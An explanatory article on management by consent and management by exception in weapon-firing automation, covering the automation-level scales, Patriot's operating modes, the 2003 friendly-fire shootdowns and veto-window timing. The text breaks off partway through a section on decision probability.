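# Management by consent and management by exception in decisions to fire weapons

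## Two ways to authorise a machine to fire

Management by consent and management by exception are two ways of dividing a decision between a person and an automated system. Under management by consent, the system prepares an action and carries it out only after a person approves. Under management by exception, it carries the action out unless a person stops it. The usual definitions come from research on airliner cockpits, where the action might be starting a descent. In a weapon, the action is firing a shot. The default, meaning what the system does if the operator gives no answer, is to hold fire under management by consent and to fire under management by exception.

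### From detection to firing

An engagement, in military usage, is an attack on one particular target. It begins when a sensor, usually a radar in air defence, picks up an object. A computer joins the successive radar returns into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and heading. The next step is to identify the track, which may be a hostile missile, a friendly aircraft, an airliner, or nothing at all. If it looks like a threat, the choice is then which target to attack first, from which launcher, with how many missiles, and when. The last steps are the decision to fire at this target, the firing itself, and a check on whether the shot hit.

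Engagement authority is the power to decide that a weapon fires at a particular target. The choice of target is only a proposal until the holder of this authority makes that decision, and every later step carries the decision out. The holder may be the operator at the console or a commander who passes the order down.

For gun crews, these steps were hardly separate. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an era in which crews found targets by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. Long-range bombers and expensive guided missiles ended this way of fighting from the mid-1950s. Commanders now wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker, and they had to keep their own fighters out of the way. Computers took over much of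 this coordination. The Missile Minder, a US command system that preceded Patriot, recommended which unit should engage which threat, and its operators could let it generate the commands for the battle automatically. Patriot, a missile system the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, has that decision logic inside the weapon itself, and its crews can run it in semi-automatic or automatic mode.

The operator's job has become what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, stress that the person intervenes only now and then, and through an automated agent. This leaves time for other tasks, so one operator might supervise several drones. In air defence, operators who once handled threats one at a time now manage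 a pool of launchers and missiles against a whole attack. Hawley and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet had a good account of what this job involves or how to train people for it.

### Ten levels, and the step from five to six

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, their sensors and their mechanical arms. It proposed ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, in place of the habitual division into manual and automatic. The table paraphrases a later version of the scale. The table's last column follows from the definitions and is not part of the scale.

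| Level | What the computer does | Result if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | No action |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one action | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Action |
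| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for a report | Action |
| 10 | Acts on its own and takes no account of the person | Action |

The effect of an operator's silence changes once on the scale, between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects. Each lower step gives the computer more of the work, first listing options, then narrowing them, then picking one. The step from 5 to 6 adds almost none, because at both levels the computer selects the action and carries it out.

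Cummings and Mitchell equate level 5 with management by consent and level 6 with management by exception. At level 5 the machine fires only after the operator approves, so a slow operator delays the shot and may lose the chance to take it as the target moves. At level 6 the machine fires unless the operator vetoes the shot in time. This veto window runs from when the operator learns of a coming shot to the last moment at which anyone can stop it. The operator therefore needs advance notice, enough time to act on it, and a working control. Without advance notice, the system is operating at level 7, where the operator learns of the action after it is over. The scale sets no minimum length for the veto window, which could be half a second or ten minutes.

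Cummings and Mitchell built a laboratory simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. With the lower levels of computer support, the operator armed and fired the weapons by hand. With the highest level, the computer did both, provided that the drone was at its assigned target, already armed, and within its scheduled attack time. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared beside that drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the action went ahead unless the operator used the box to veto it. The operator remained responsible for judging whether each arming and firing was appropriate.

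### The definitions from the cockpit

In aviation, the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" come from Charles Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). Billings, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, was concerned that capable autopilots and flight computers were leaving pilots with too little to do. He laid out a range of roles for the pilot, from flying by hand to autonomous operation, and placed both arrangements near the autonomous end.

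He defined management by consent as an arrangement in which automation, once given its goals, runs by itself but needs the manager's consent before it starts a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. He knew of no earlier case in aircraft automation. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the mission requires and does so unless the pilot objects. Flight management systems already worked this way in 1991. They flew an entire programmed route unless the crew entered a change, most often because air traffic control had altered the clearance during descent.

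Billings leaned towards management by consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do and gives them a chance to intervene. He required that the consent be informed, and he wanted more research on how to stop it from becoming perfunctory.

In his memorandum, he also remarked that, taken to its logical conclusion, even a yaw damper (a device that steadies an aircraft's nose against side-to-side swings) runs by consent, because the pilot can switch it off. By that reasoning, nearly everything with an off switch runs by consent, including a missile battery in automatic mode. For weapons, the distinction between consent and exception is useful only if consent means approving a particular shot. A commander who switches a battery to automatic has instead consented to a class of future shots at targets that nobody has yet seen.

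A pilot who notices halfway through a descent that it is wrong can also level off, whereas an operator has little or no chance to correct a missile in flight. Under management by exception, the operator's ability to intervene is therefore limited almost entirely to the interval before launch.

### "Unless revoked": the PACT scale

A British project put both arrangements side by side on one scale, for use in combat aircraft. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper for a NATO symposium in 2002, describe the Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit, which explored automated help for fast-jet pilots under heavy mental load. Its scale, PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), has six levels:

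- **0, commanded:** the pilot does the task without help.
- **1, at call:** the computer gives advice on request.
- **2, advisory:** the computer gives advice unasked.
- **3, in support:** the computer gives advice and acts on it if the pilot authorises the action.
- **4, direct support:** the computer acts on its own advice unless the pilot revokes the action.
- **5, automatic:** the computer has full control of the task, and the pilot can interrupt it.

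PACT level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. Sheridan and Verplank number the same arrangements 5 and 6. Taylor and colleagues describe the computer as backing up the pilot at PACT level 3 and the pilot as backing up the computer at level 4.

In PACT, each task has its own level, set under what its designers call a contract between pilot and machine. The pilot can choose levels while planning the mission, change them in flight, and agree in advance to rules under which they change automatically. In the project's demonstration, the release of chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses enemy radar, was preset to automatic. Under set conditions, such as when less than 30 per cent of the chaff remained, the task could drop to level 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1.

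Such rules can change management by consent into management by exception. The paper's main subject is spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose their sense of the aircraft's attitude or motion. For a pilot who knows he is disoriented and cannot overcome it, Taylor and colleagues propose that recovery of the flight controls move from level 3 to level 4, on cues from the aircraft, the mission plan and the pilot's physiology. This is system-invoked authority: the machine gains the power to act when it detects a certain condition, without anyone granting that power at the time. The pilot is then left with only a veto, when he is least able to use it. This is sensible for levelling an aircraft, because an incapacitated pilot almost certainly wants the aircraft level. It would be much harder to defend for a weapon, because an operator's incapacity is no evidence about the target.

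### In the loop and on the loop

Policy debates use other terms, and a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national-security outlet, gives the common definitions. With a human *in the loop*, a system can select targets and apply force only with human authorisation. With a human *on the loop*, it does so without authorisation, but under the supervision of someone who can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, it does so with neither authorisation nor supervision. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons has its own category for supervised systems.

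Roughly, "in the loop" means management by consent and "on the loop" means management by exception. The article's Ukrainian examples fit this distinction well enough. Avengers, a platform that searches drone and camera footage for military equipment, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets in a week. It does not fire weapons, and people validate the targets and assign the munitions. Octopus, an interceptor drone, can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception.

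"In the loop" and "on the loop" are broader than management by consent and management by exception, though. "In the loop" covers everything from level 1 to level 5. It includes both a gunner who aims by hand and an operator who presses a key to accept the computer's only suggestion, but only the second is management by consent. "On the loop" is even looser. It covers level 6, where the supervisor learns of each shot beforehand and has a window in which to veto it, but it can also cover a system that gives no warning of individual shots, provided that someone is watching and can shut it down. If an interceptor fires within fractions of a second, a supervisor may be able to halt the rest of the series but has too little time to veto the shot in progress.

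The loop terms also don't specify what the person authorises. Someone may approve a target hours before a weapon strikes it, or may approve a list, an area or a type of object. Whether any of these approvals puts a human in the loop for the eventual shot depends on how much can change before the weapon fires. "Consent" is also ambiguous unless the act is specified, so here it means approval of a particular shot at a particular target.

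### One track, two meanings of silence

Suppose a radar defending a site is tracking a single object 40 kilometres away. The object is closing at 400 metres a second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The computer takes 30 seconds to classify it and choose a launcher, by which time the object is 28 kilometres away. A box then opens on the operator's screen with the object's speed and heading, the label "hostile", the chosen launcher and a countdown. To hit the object at a safe distance, the missile has to leave before the object comes within 20 kilometres, so the countdown starts at 20 seconds. Below the screen is one switch with two positions, *engage* and *hold*.

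The screen, the switch, the operator and the 20 seconds are the same under both arrangements, so a reader cannot tell from this description which one is in force.

| Operator's answer within 20 seconds | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Shot | Shot |
| Hold | No shot | No shot |
| None | No shot | Shot |

An operator who always answered in time would get the same results from either arrangement. They differ only in the bottom row, where no answer reaches the weapon, and this can happen for several reasons. The operator may agree with the computer and see no need to act. She may be unsure and still looking for a reason to press *hold*, she may be busy with something else, or she may have pressed the switch on a broken circuit. The weapon receives the same input in every case. Without an answer, a weapon under management by consent lets an attacking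 missile through, while one under management by exception shoots down an airliner that the computer has mislabelled.

Actual equipment is rarely so simple. A system built for management by exception may offer only a veto, as the boxes in the drone simulation did, so even a confident operator cannot record agreement.

### Different levels for different steps

A single number can't fully describe a weapon's automation, because gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out can each be automated to a different degree. In the example, the radar detects and tracks, and the computer labels the track "hostile" and picks the launcher, all without human help. The computer waits for the operator only before firing, either for approval or for the time to object to run out. In a different design, a person might identify the tracks, and the weapon might then fire automatically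 at any track that person declares hostile.

Cummings and Mitchell make a similar point about drones, which are controlled through nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and its weapons. A person who has to fly each aircraft by hand has little attention left for the other loops, so one operator can handle several drones only if the innermost loop is fully automatic. They criticise earlier experiments for giving all the loops the same level of automation, which made it hard to tell what had helped the operators. In their own study, they kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the support for managing the mission and its weapons.

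For weapons, the level of automation in identifying targets matters as much as the level in firing. Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft, especially in the 2003 Iraq war, to the misclassification of tracks, an error that occurs before the operator can approve or veto an attack. If the label on the screen is wrong and the operator cannot check it independently, they rely on the same mistake whether they press *engage* under management by consent or let the countdown run out under management by exception.

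## Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, and the 2003 shootdowns

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is management by consent, and its automatic mode is management by exception. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

Much of the public knowledge of the two modes comes from John Hawley, lead author of the 2005 primer and an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) describes *Patriot Wars* as a mostly personal story. He has a stake in how people explain the shootdowns, because he had warned against automatic mode in 1992 and later led the Army's effort to make crews more vigilant. The official inquiries cover the crews' information and orders in more detail than the modes.

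### The decision cycle in each mode

A Patriot battery, which the Army also calls a fire unit, has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it can grant or refuse permission to fire. Hawley divides the path from detection to interception into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act.

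In the first step, the system detects and classifies an object, and the crew adds information from other sources, such as reports from other units. In the second, the crew judges whether the object is a valid target under its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire. The third step is the decision to fire, and it is the only step where the two modes differ. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In the fourth step, the missile flies to its target, and an operator can still abort it. Patriot is therefore a partial exception to the rule that nobody can take back a shot, though the flight may last only seconds.

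The change of mode also affects the crew's work at the first two steps. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until the crew has decided about the track. In automatic mode, the system's own classification is enough to fire, and a crew that is still checking must halt the shot to finish. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points", his term for places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

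Semi-automatic mode, by contrast, was a small step from Hawk, the missile system that came before Patriot. It gave operators somewhat more computer support and left the decision to fire with them. Hawley and colleagues describe the switch to automatic as trading control, meaning that a task is handed over to the computer. The alternative is sharing control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of the task at the same time.

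### Logic from a nuclear missile shield

Hawley asked an engineer at Patriot's prime contractor where the logic for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on Hawley's retelling of that one conversation.

Safeguard's designers built it to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once its operators authorized it to engage, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable, because few friendly objects fly at that height and a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, where a radar track is more often ambiguous and may well be friendly.

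Between the late 1970s and Patriot's fielding in January 1984, Hawley worked on a series of studies of how the Army should use the system. Some officers favoured automatic mode as the normal way to fight. The studies suggested otherwise, at least for aircraft attacks, because the engagement logic could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The first guidance to units was therefore not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because the logic already existed and because some Cold War battles might have required it.

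From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that ability against Iraqi Scuds in automatic mode. A ballistic missile arrives too fast, and intercepting it takes too many calculations, for an operator to direct the engagement in semi-automatic mode. Hawley accepts this, but he objects to the Army's later decision to make automatic mode its normal practice.

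Patriot became famous in the Gulf War. An Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, quotes General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, predicting that historians would single it out as the key to the campaign. Its record is much less certain. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes a long public dispute over the two official Army studies and a critical analysis by two MIT scientists. The manufacturer and the military claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Congress's General Accounting Office later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds.

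Even a perfect record against Scuds would not have shown how often automatic mode misidentifies friendly aircraft as missiles. Hawley does mention several anecdotal reports from 1991 of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. He says the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience and did not act on the near misses. He wrote the first version of the primer in 1992 to argue for caution, without success.

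Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Defense Department, told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that tests across the services as far back as the early 1990s had shown air-defence units having communication problems when they tried to tell friend from foe. His criticism did not cover Hawley's concern, which was what the weapon does once the identification is wrong.

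### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's part in the 2003 war. Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general mission against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success, and judged the missile defence a substantial success.

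The board also found that the "operating protocol was largely automatic", and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It considered such a design right for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were only nine missile engagements in 30 days, against some 41,000 coalition flights. The radars of about 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

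US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But they fired in only 11 engagements during the war, nine of them against real ballistic missiles, so two in 11, or 18 per cent, killed friendly airmen. The second rate is closer to what an operator needs to know when the system proposes a shot. The rate was even higher for supposed anti-radiation missiles, because the only engagement of one destroyed the Tornado.

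Crews also had little help telling the two apart. Military aircraft carry equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF), which answers a coded radio query from the ground. The board found that the encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships also did not reliably share and match their tracks. A battery's closest link was to its own battalion headquarters, and that link was sometimes weak.

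### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Tornado, tail number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), the pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard. The main public source is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

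The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, and they launched.

The board traced the false label partly to the criteria in Patriot's computer. Programmers had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought criteria based on the known Iraqi threat would have been much narrower. The IFF check, which should have caught the mistake, failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The aircraft's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit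 gave no warning. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew could not easily check the label against anything else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board considered it likely that a wider view of the airspace would have improved the crew's chances of recognising the Tornado as friendly despite its silent IFF.

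US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command blamed the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but counted those rules among the contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the crew's training, the firing doctrine and the planning of the aircraft's route.

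The public record does not settle whether the crew approved the shot or declined to stop it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide *whether* to engage, which suggests semi-automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board found that the protocol was largely automatic, and Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. None of the three states which mode this battery was in.

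The mode matters because, according to another British finding, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had delayed firing. In semi-automatic mode, hesitating would have been enough to delay the launch, but in automatic mode the missile would have launched unless the crew decided to halt the engagement. Training had not prepared the crew to wait or to intervene. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

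### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley interprets this as a way to get a "second look" before the system could fire. Because a launcher on standby cannot shoot, the batteries could stay in automatic mode, and the rule for firing did not change.

| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
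| Semi-automatic | No shot | Shot if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No shot | Shot unless an operator halts it |

When the launchers are on standby, Patriot does not fire in either mode, so a commander cannot tell which mode is set from the fact that nothing is firing. Once the launchers are ready, an operator must still authorise a shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode nothing further prevents the system from firing at a hostile track on the screen.

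Pressure on the crews was growing. On 24 March, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody. An account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot unit. He described operators who saw incoming ballistic missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real or a computer error.

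### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Lieutenant Nathan White was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary of Central Command's investigation, published that December. One Patriot battery identified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the Information Coordination Center, the command post above it. The centre designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting.

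The reports reinforced one another, and according to the summary, the operators at both batteries and at the centre became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile. In the passage that NBC News quotes, the centre then "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", two interceptors were launched, and the way the battery obtained launch status broke proper procedures. The summary does not specify which procedures.

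According to Hawley, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted to prepare for an engagement but did not intend to start one. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, however, and the system had already classified a track as one, so it fired as soon as a launcher became ready. Hawley thinks that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under the pressure of the moment.

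Standby had stopped the automatic shots without giving anyone a separate way to approve one. The only human act left between the track and the launch was the order to ready the launchers, so that order had the effect of consent, although the man who gave it did not mean to approve a shot. He also gave it from the battalion's post, while the mode was set at the batteries. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers and produced a request for authorisation, and someone could still have reviewed the track before launch.

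Central Command's quoted wording fits Hawley's account but does not confirm it, because the published extracts leave out the mode and the director's intention. The Washington Post paraphrases the same passage as saying that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, someone decided to fire, and the case is a plain misidentification. An order to "launch status" is closer to Hawley's version, and the breach of procedure would make sense if a step meant only as preparation released the missiles. However, Hawley is the only public source for the claim that nobody intended the shot.

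Hawley also disagrees with Central Command about what the radars detected. The official account is that operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says the radar showed a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference, and the aircraft was only nearby. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead. If Hawley is right, the second battery's report may have had the same cause as the first battery's, which would make it weaker confirmation than everyone assumed.

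The Defense Science Board, which heard several briefings on the friendly-fire cases, cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes. In both versions, the system showed a ballistic missile. The crews believed it, and no published account mentions anyone doubting it before the launch. No public source gives the time available for a veto, and the official summary says only that the centre had to launch quickly.

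The Army later replaced the standby practice. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Like standby, it prevents automatic fire, but the launchers can stay ready, and operators now authorize fire at a particular target.

### The missed abort and the reprimand

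An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general. Hawley reports that the board faulted him for not terminating the engagement after launch, when in its view he had enough evidence to do so. The reprimand was therefore for not using the last available veto, rather than for the order that had led to the launch.

Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by what became known only later. He argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, in a culture where people insisted the system was reliable. He also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, since they had fired at what the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

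The little that is public about the timing supports Hawley. White's father told reporters that his son had radioed that he saw the launch, then tried to evade, and that the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, conclude that a track which two batteries had confirmed was false, and get an abort to the missiles. The board may have had evidence that made this a more reasonable expectation, but the press reports on Central Command's summary mention none. Hawley does not dispute that the signs were there, but he argues that a crew with this training could not fairly have been expected to act on them.

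It is unclear whether anyone ever issued the reprimand. When Central Command released its summary, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the command had found disciplinary action unwarranted. White's father, himself a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished either.

### The Air Force takes the decision away

Patriot units in Iraq were under the Air Force's operational control. After the second shootdown, according to Hawley, the Air Force withdrew the units' engagement authority, even for self-defence. A battery could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically authorised the shot.

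This was management by consent, but a distant headquarters gave the consent instead of the crew. The order would have prevented the self-defence shot at the Tornado, but it would also have made an actual missile attack much harder to stop, because a battery under fire would have had to report the track and receive a decision before the last moment for a launch. Hawley judges that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this, and that the order in effect removed Patriot from combat.

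Nobody found out what harm the rule would have done, because no further ballistic missiles required a Patriot shot, and the batteries fired no more interceptors in that campaign. Hawley calls this luck. In 2017 he wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

Faster communication can recover some of the lost time. In December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed a satellite radio link among the improvements to Patriot. The link gave the battalion's command post voice and data contact with the headquarters that holds identification and engagement authority. The Defense Science Board instead recommended more oversight and control by the operators in the battery, with new software, displays and training to support them.

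### When a crew cannot use its veto

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Operators can halt a shot in automatic mode, but they will do so only if they recognise a reason to, and a crew that has learned to trust every label will let every shot go ahead. Defence Department policy has long required "positive human control" over such systems. In Hawley's experience, nobody ever defined the term clearly, and developers treated the mere presence of a person at the console as enough to satisfy it.

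The inquiries support the premise that crews were poorly trained. The Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system. The Army's board of inquiry, as Hawley quotes it in Armed Forces Journal, criticised rote drills and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". It added that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to so limited a standard. Hawley's conclusion that poor training made the system fully automatic in practice is his own judgement, and he offers no measurement of how often a better-trained crew would have stopped a bad shot.

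Hawley criticizes the standard to which Patriot crews were trained. Before 2003, he writes, training aimed to certify crews for duty and measured them by how well they carried out set procedures, so they handled unusual situations as badly as the software did. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but it meant that they had met the Army's standard, which covered generic threats and left out false alarms.

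His claim is about automated operation, but it also applies to management by consent. A crew that trusts a wrong label will approve the shot, as the crew that shot down the Tornado may have done. But when a poorly trained crew is too confused or distracted to answer, the system holds fire under management by consent and fires under management by exception.

Better training may not be enough either. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and Hawley came to doubt that anyone could say what training would be adequate. He called it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still does not want to abolish automatic mode, because he thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles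 would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each engagement.

After 2003 the Army began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, and it added incidents like the two shootdowns to their training. But it did not make the training much longer, and routine reassignments still moved people out of the control station before they became proficient. In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software, especially when events departed from the script.

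## How long a veto window lasts and how much a person can do in it

Even a well-trained crew needs time to use a veto. The target's speed and distance limit that time, because a missile launched too late will intercept the target too close to the site the battery is defending, or miss it. The veto window cannot extend past the last moment when a launch could still protect the site, and the computer and the launcher use up part of the time before then.

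### From detection to the last useful launch

Suppose a target flies straight at a defended site at speed *v*, and a radar at the site detects it at distance *R*. An interceptor launched from the site, with average speed *u*, must meet the target at distance *r*. The computer takes *c* seconds to classify the target, and the launcher takes *d* seconds to get a missile away after the order to fire. The longest possible veto window, *W*, is then:

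*W* = (*R* − *r*)/*v* − *r*/*u* − *c* − *d*

In a hypothetical case, a radar detects a target 60 kilometres away, closing at 1,000 metres a second. An interceptor that averages 1,200 metres a second must meet it 10 kilometres out. The target covers the 50 kilometres to the meeting point in 50 seconds. The interceptor takes 8.3 seconds to get there, so it has to leave within 41.7 seconds of detection. If classification takes 10 seconds and the launch delay is 3 seconds, about 29 seconds remain for the operator.

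The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the hypothetical case | Longest veto window |
|---|---|
| None | 29 seconds |
| Interceptor averages 2,400 m/s | 33 seconds |
| Classification takes 20 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Interceptor must meet the target 20 km out | 10 seconds |
| Radar detects the target at 40 km | 9 seconds |
| Target flies at 2,000 m/s | 4 seconds |

Doubling the interceptor's speed lengthens the veto window by only 4 seconds, while losing 20 kilometres of detection range shortens it by 20 seconds. A faster interceptor therefore can't make up much of the time a crew loses when hills or the curve of the earth hide a low-flying target from its radar. If the target flies faster than about 2,340 metres a second, the operator has no veto window.

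The formula gives only an upper limit, because an automated weapon does not have to wait for the last useful launch. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, Patriot fired as soon as a launcher became ready. Waiting until the last moment leaves the battery no time for a second try if the interceptor misses.

Suppose the commander wants to keep that second try, and the battery needs 3 seconds after the first attempt to see whether it worked. The second missile must still leave by 41.7 seconds, so the first has to reach the target much earlier, when the target is about 24 kilometres away. That leaves the operator about 2 seconds to veto the first shot, instead of 29. The length of a veto window therefore depends partly on how many attempts the commander wants, which is a choice about risk.

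### Several targets at once

Suppose four such targets appear together and the operator needs 8 seconds to review each one. She finishes the first three after 8, 16 and 24 seconds. The fourth review would end at 32 seconds, about 3 seconds too late, so the default determines whether the weapon fires at that target.

The calculation assumes that she reviews the targets one at a time. Research on attention gives this some support. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) cites the single-channel theory, which holds that people cannot perform several high-speed tasks at once. If one target is doubtful and takes 15 seconds instead of 8, she has time for only one more, so the targets that most need a person's judgement leave the least time for the others.

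If the targets arrive at intervals, she can keep up for longer. With a new target every 8 seconds or more, she never falls behind. With one every 5 seconds, she starts each review a little closer to its deadline than the last, and the eighth target is the first she fails to finish in time. Short exercises can therefore give a false impression of what an operator can handle. In a test with six targets at 5-second intervals, she would review every one in time.

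Management by exception looks attractive in a large attack because the weapon keeps firing when the operator falls behind. Hawley, who would keep automatic mode for such attacks, warns that operators can stay "too closely on-the-loop", meaning that they distrust the automation and give it too little freedom to handle the attack.

Cummings and colleagues compared simulator studies to see how many vehicles one person could supervise. The number settled at four or five when the operator had some automated help with navigation and approved the computer's proposals for the mission. It rose to eight to twelve only in studies that the researchers associate with management by exception in navigation or mission decisions.

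The researchers' own table makes the second finding less clear. The highest number, twelve, came from a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles in which navigation was fully automatic, but the researchers rated its mission decisions as management by consent. The operator could handle more missiles because automation flew them, and she still approved the mission decisions. The comparison is also limited because the researchers assigned the levels of automation after the fact and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

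The number of vehicles an operator controls is also a poor guide to how many decisions they face at once, since a drone on a long transit may need nothing from them for minutes. The review describes an experiment in which operators did well under a light workload whatever support they had, but did worse under a heavy workload. A related model, which penalized missed targets and delays, predicted that an operator would do best with two to four armed drones and much worse with more than about five.

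### The chance of deciding in time

A fixed 8 seconds per target is a simplification, because the same person will decide some cases at a glance and need longer for others. A more realistic model uses the probability *s*(*W*) that the operator reaches a decision within a window of *W* seconds. In the remaining share of cases, 1 − *s*(*W*), the default applies.

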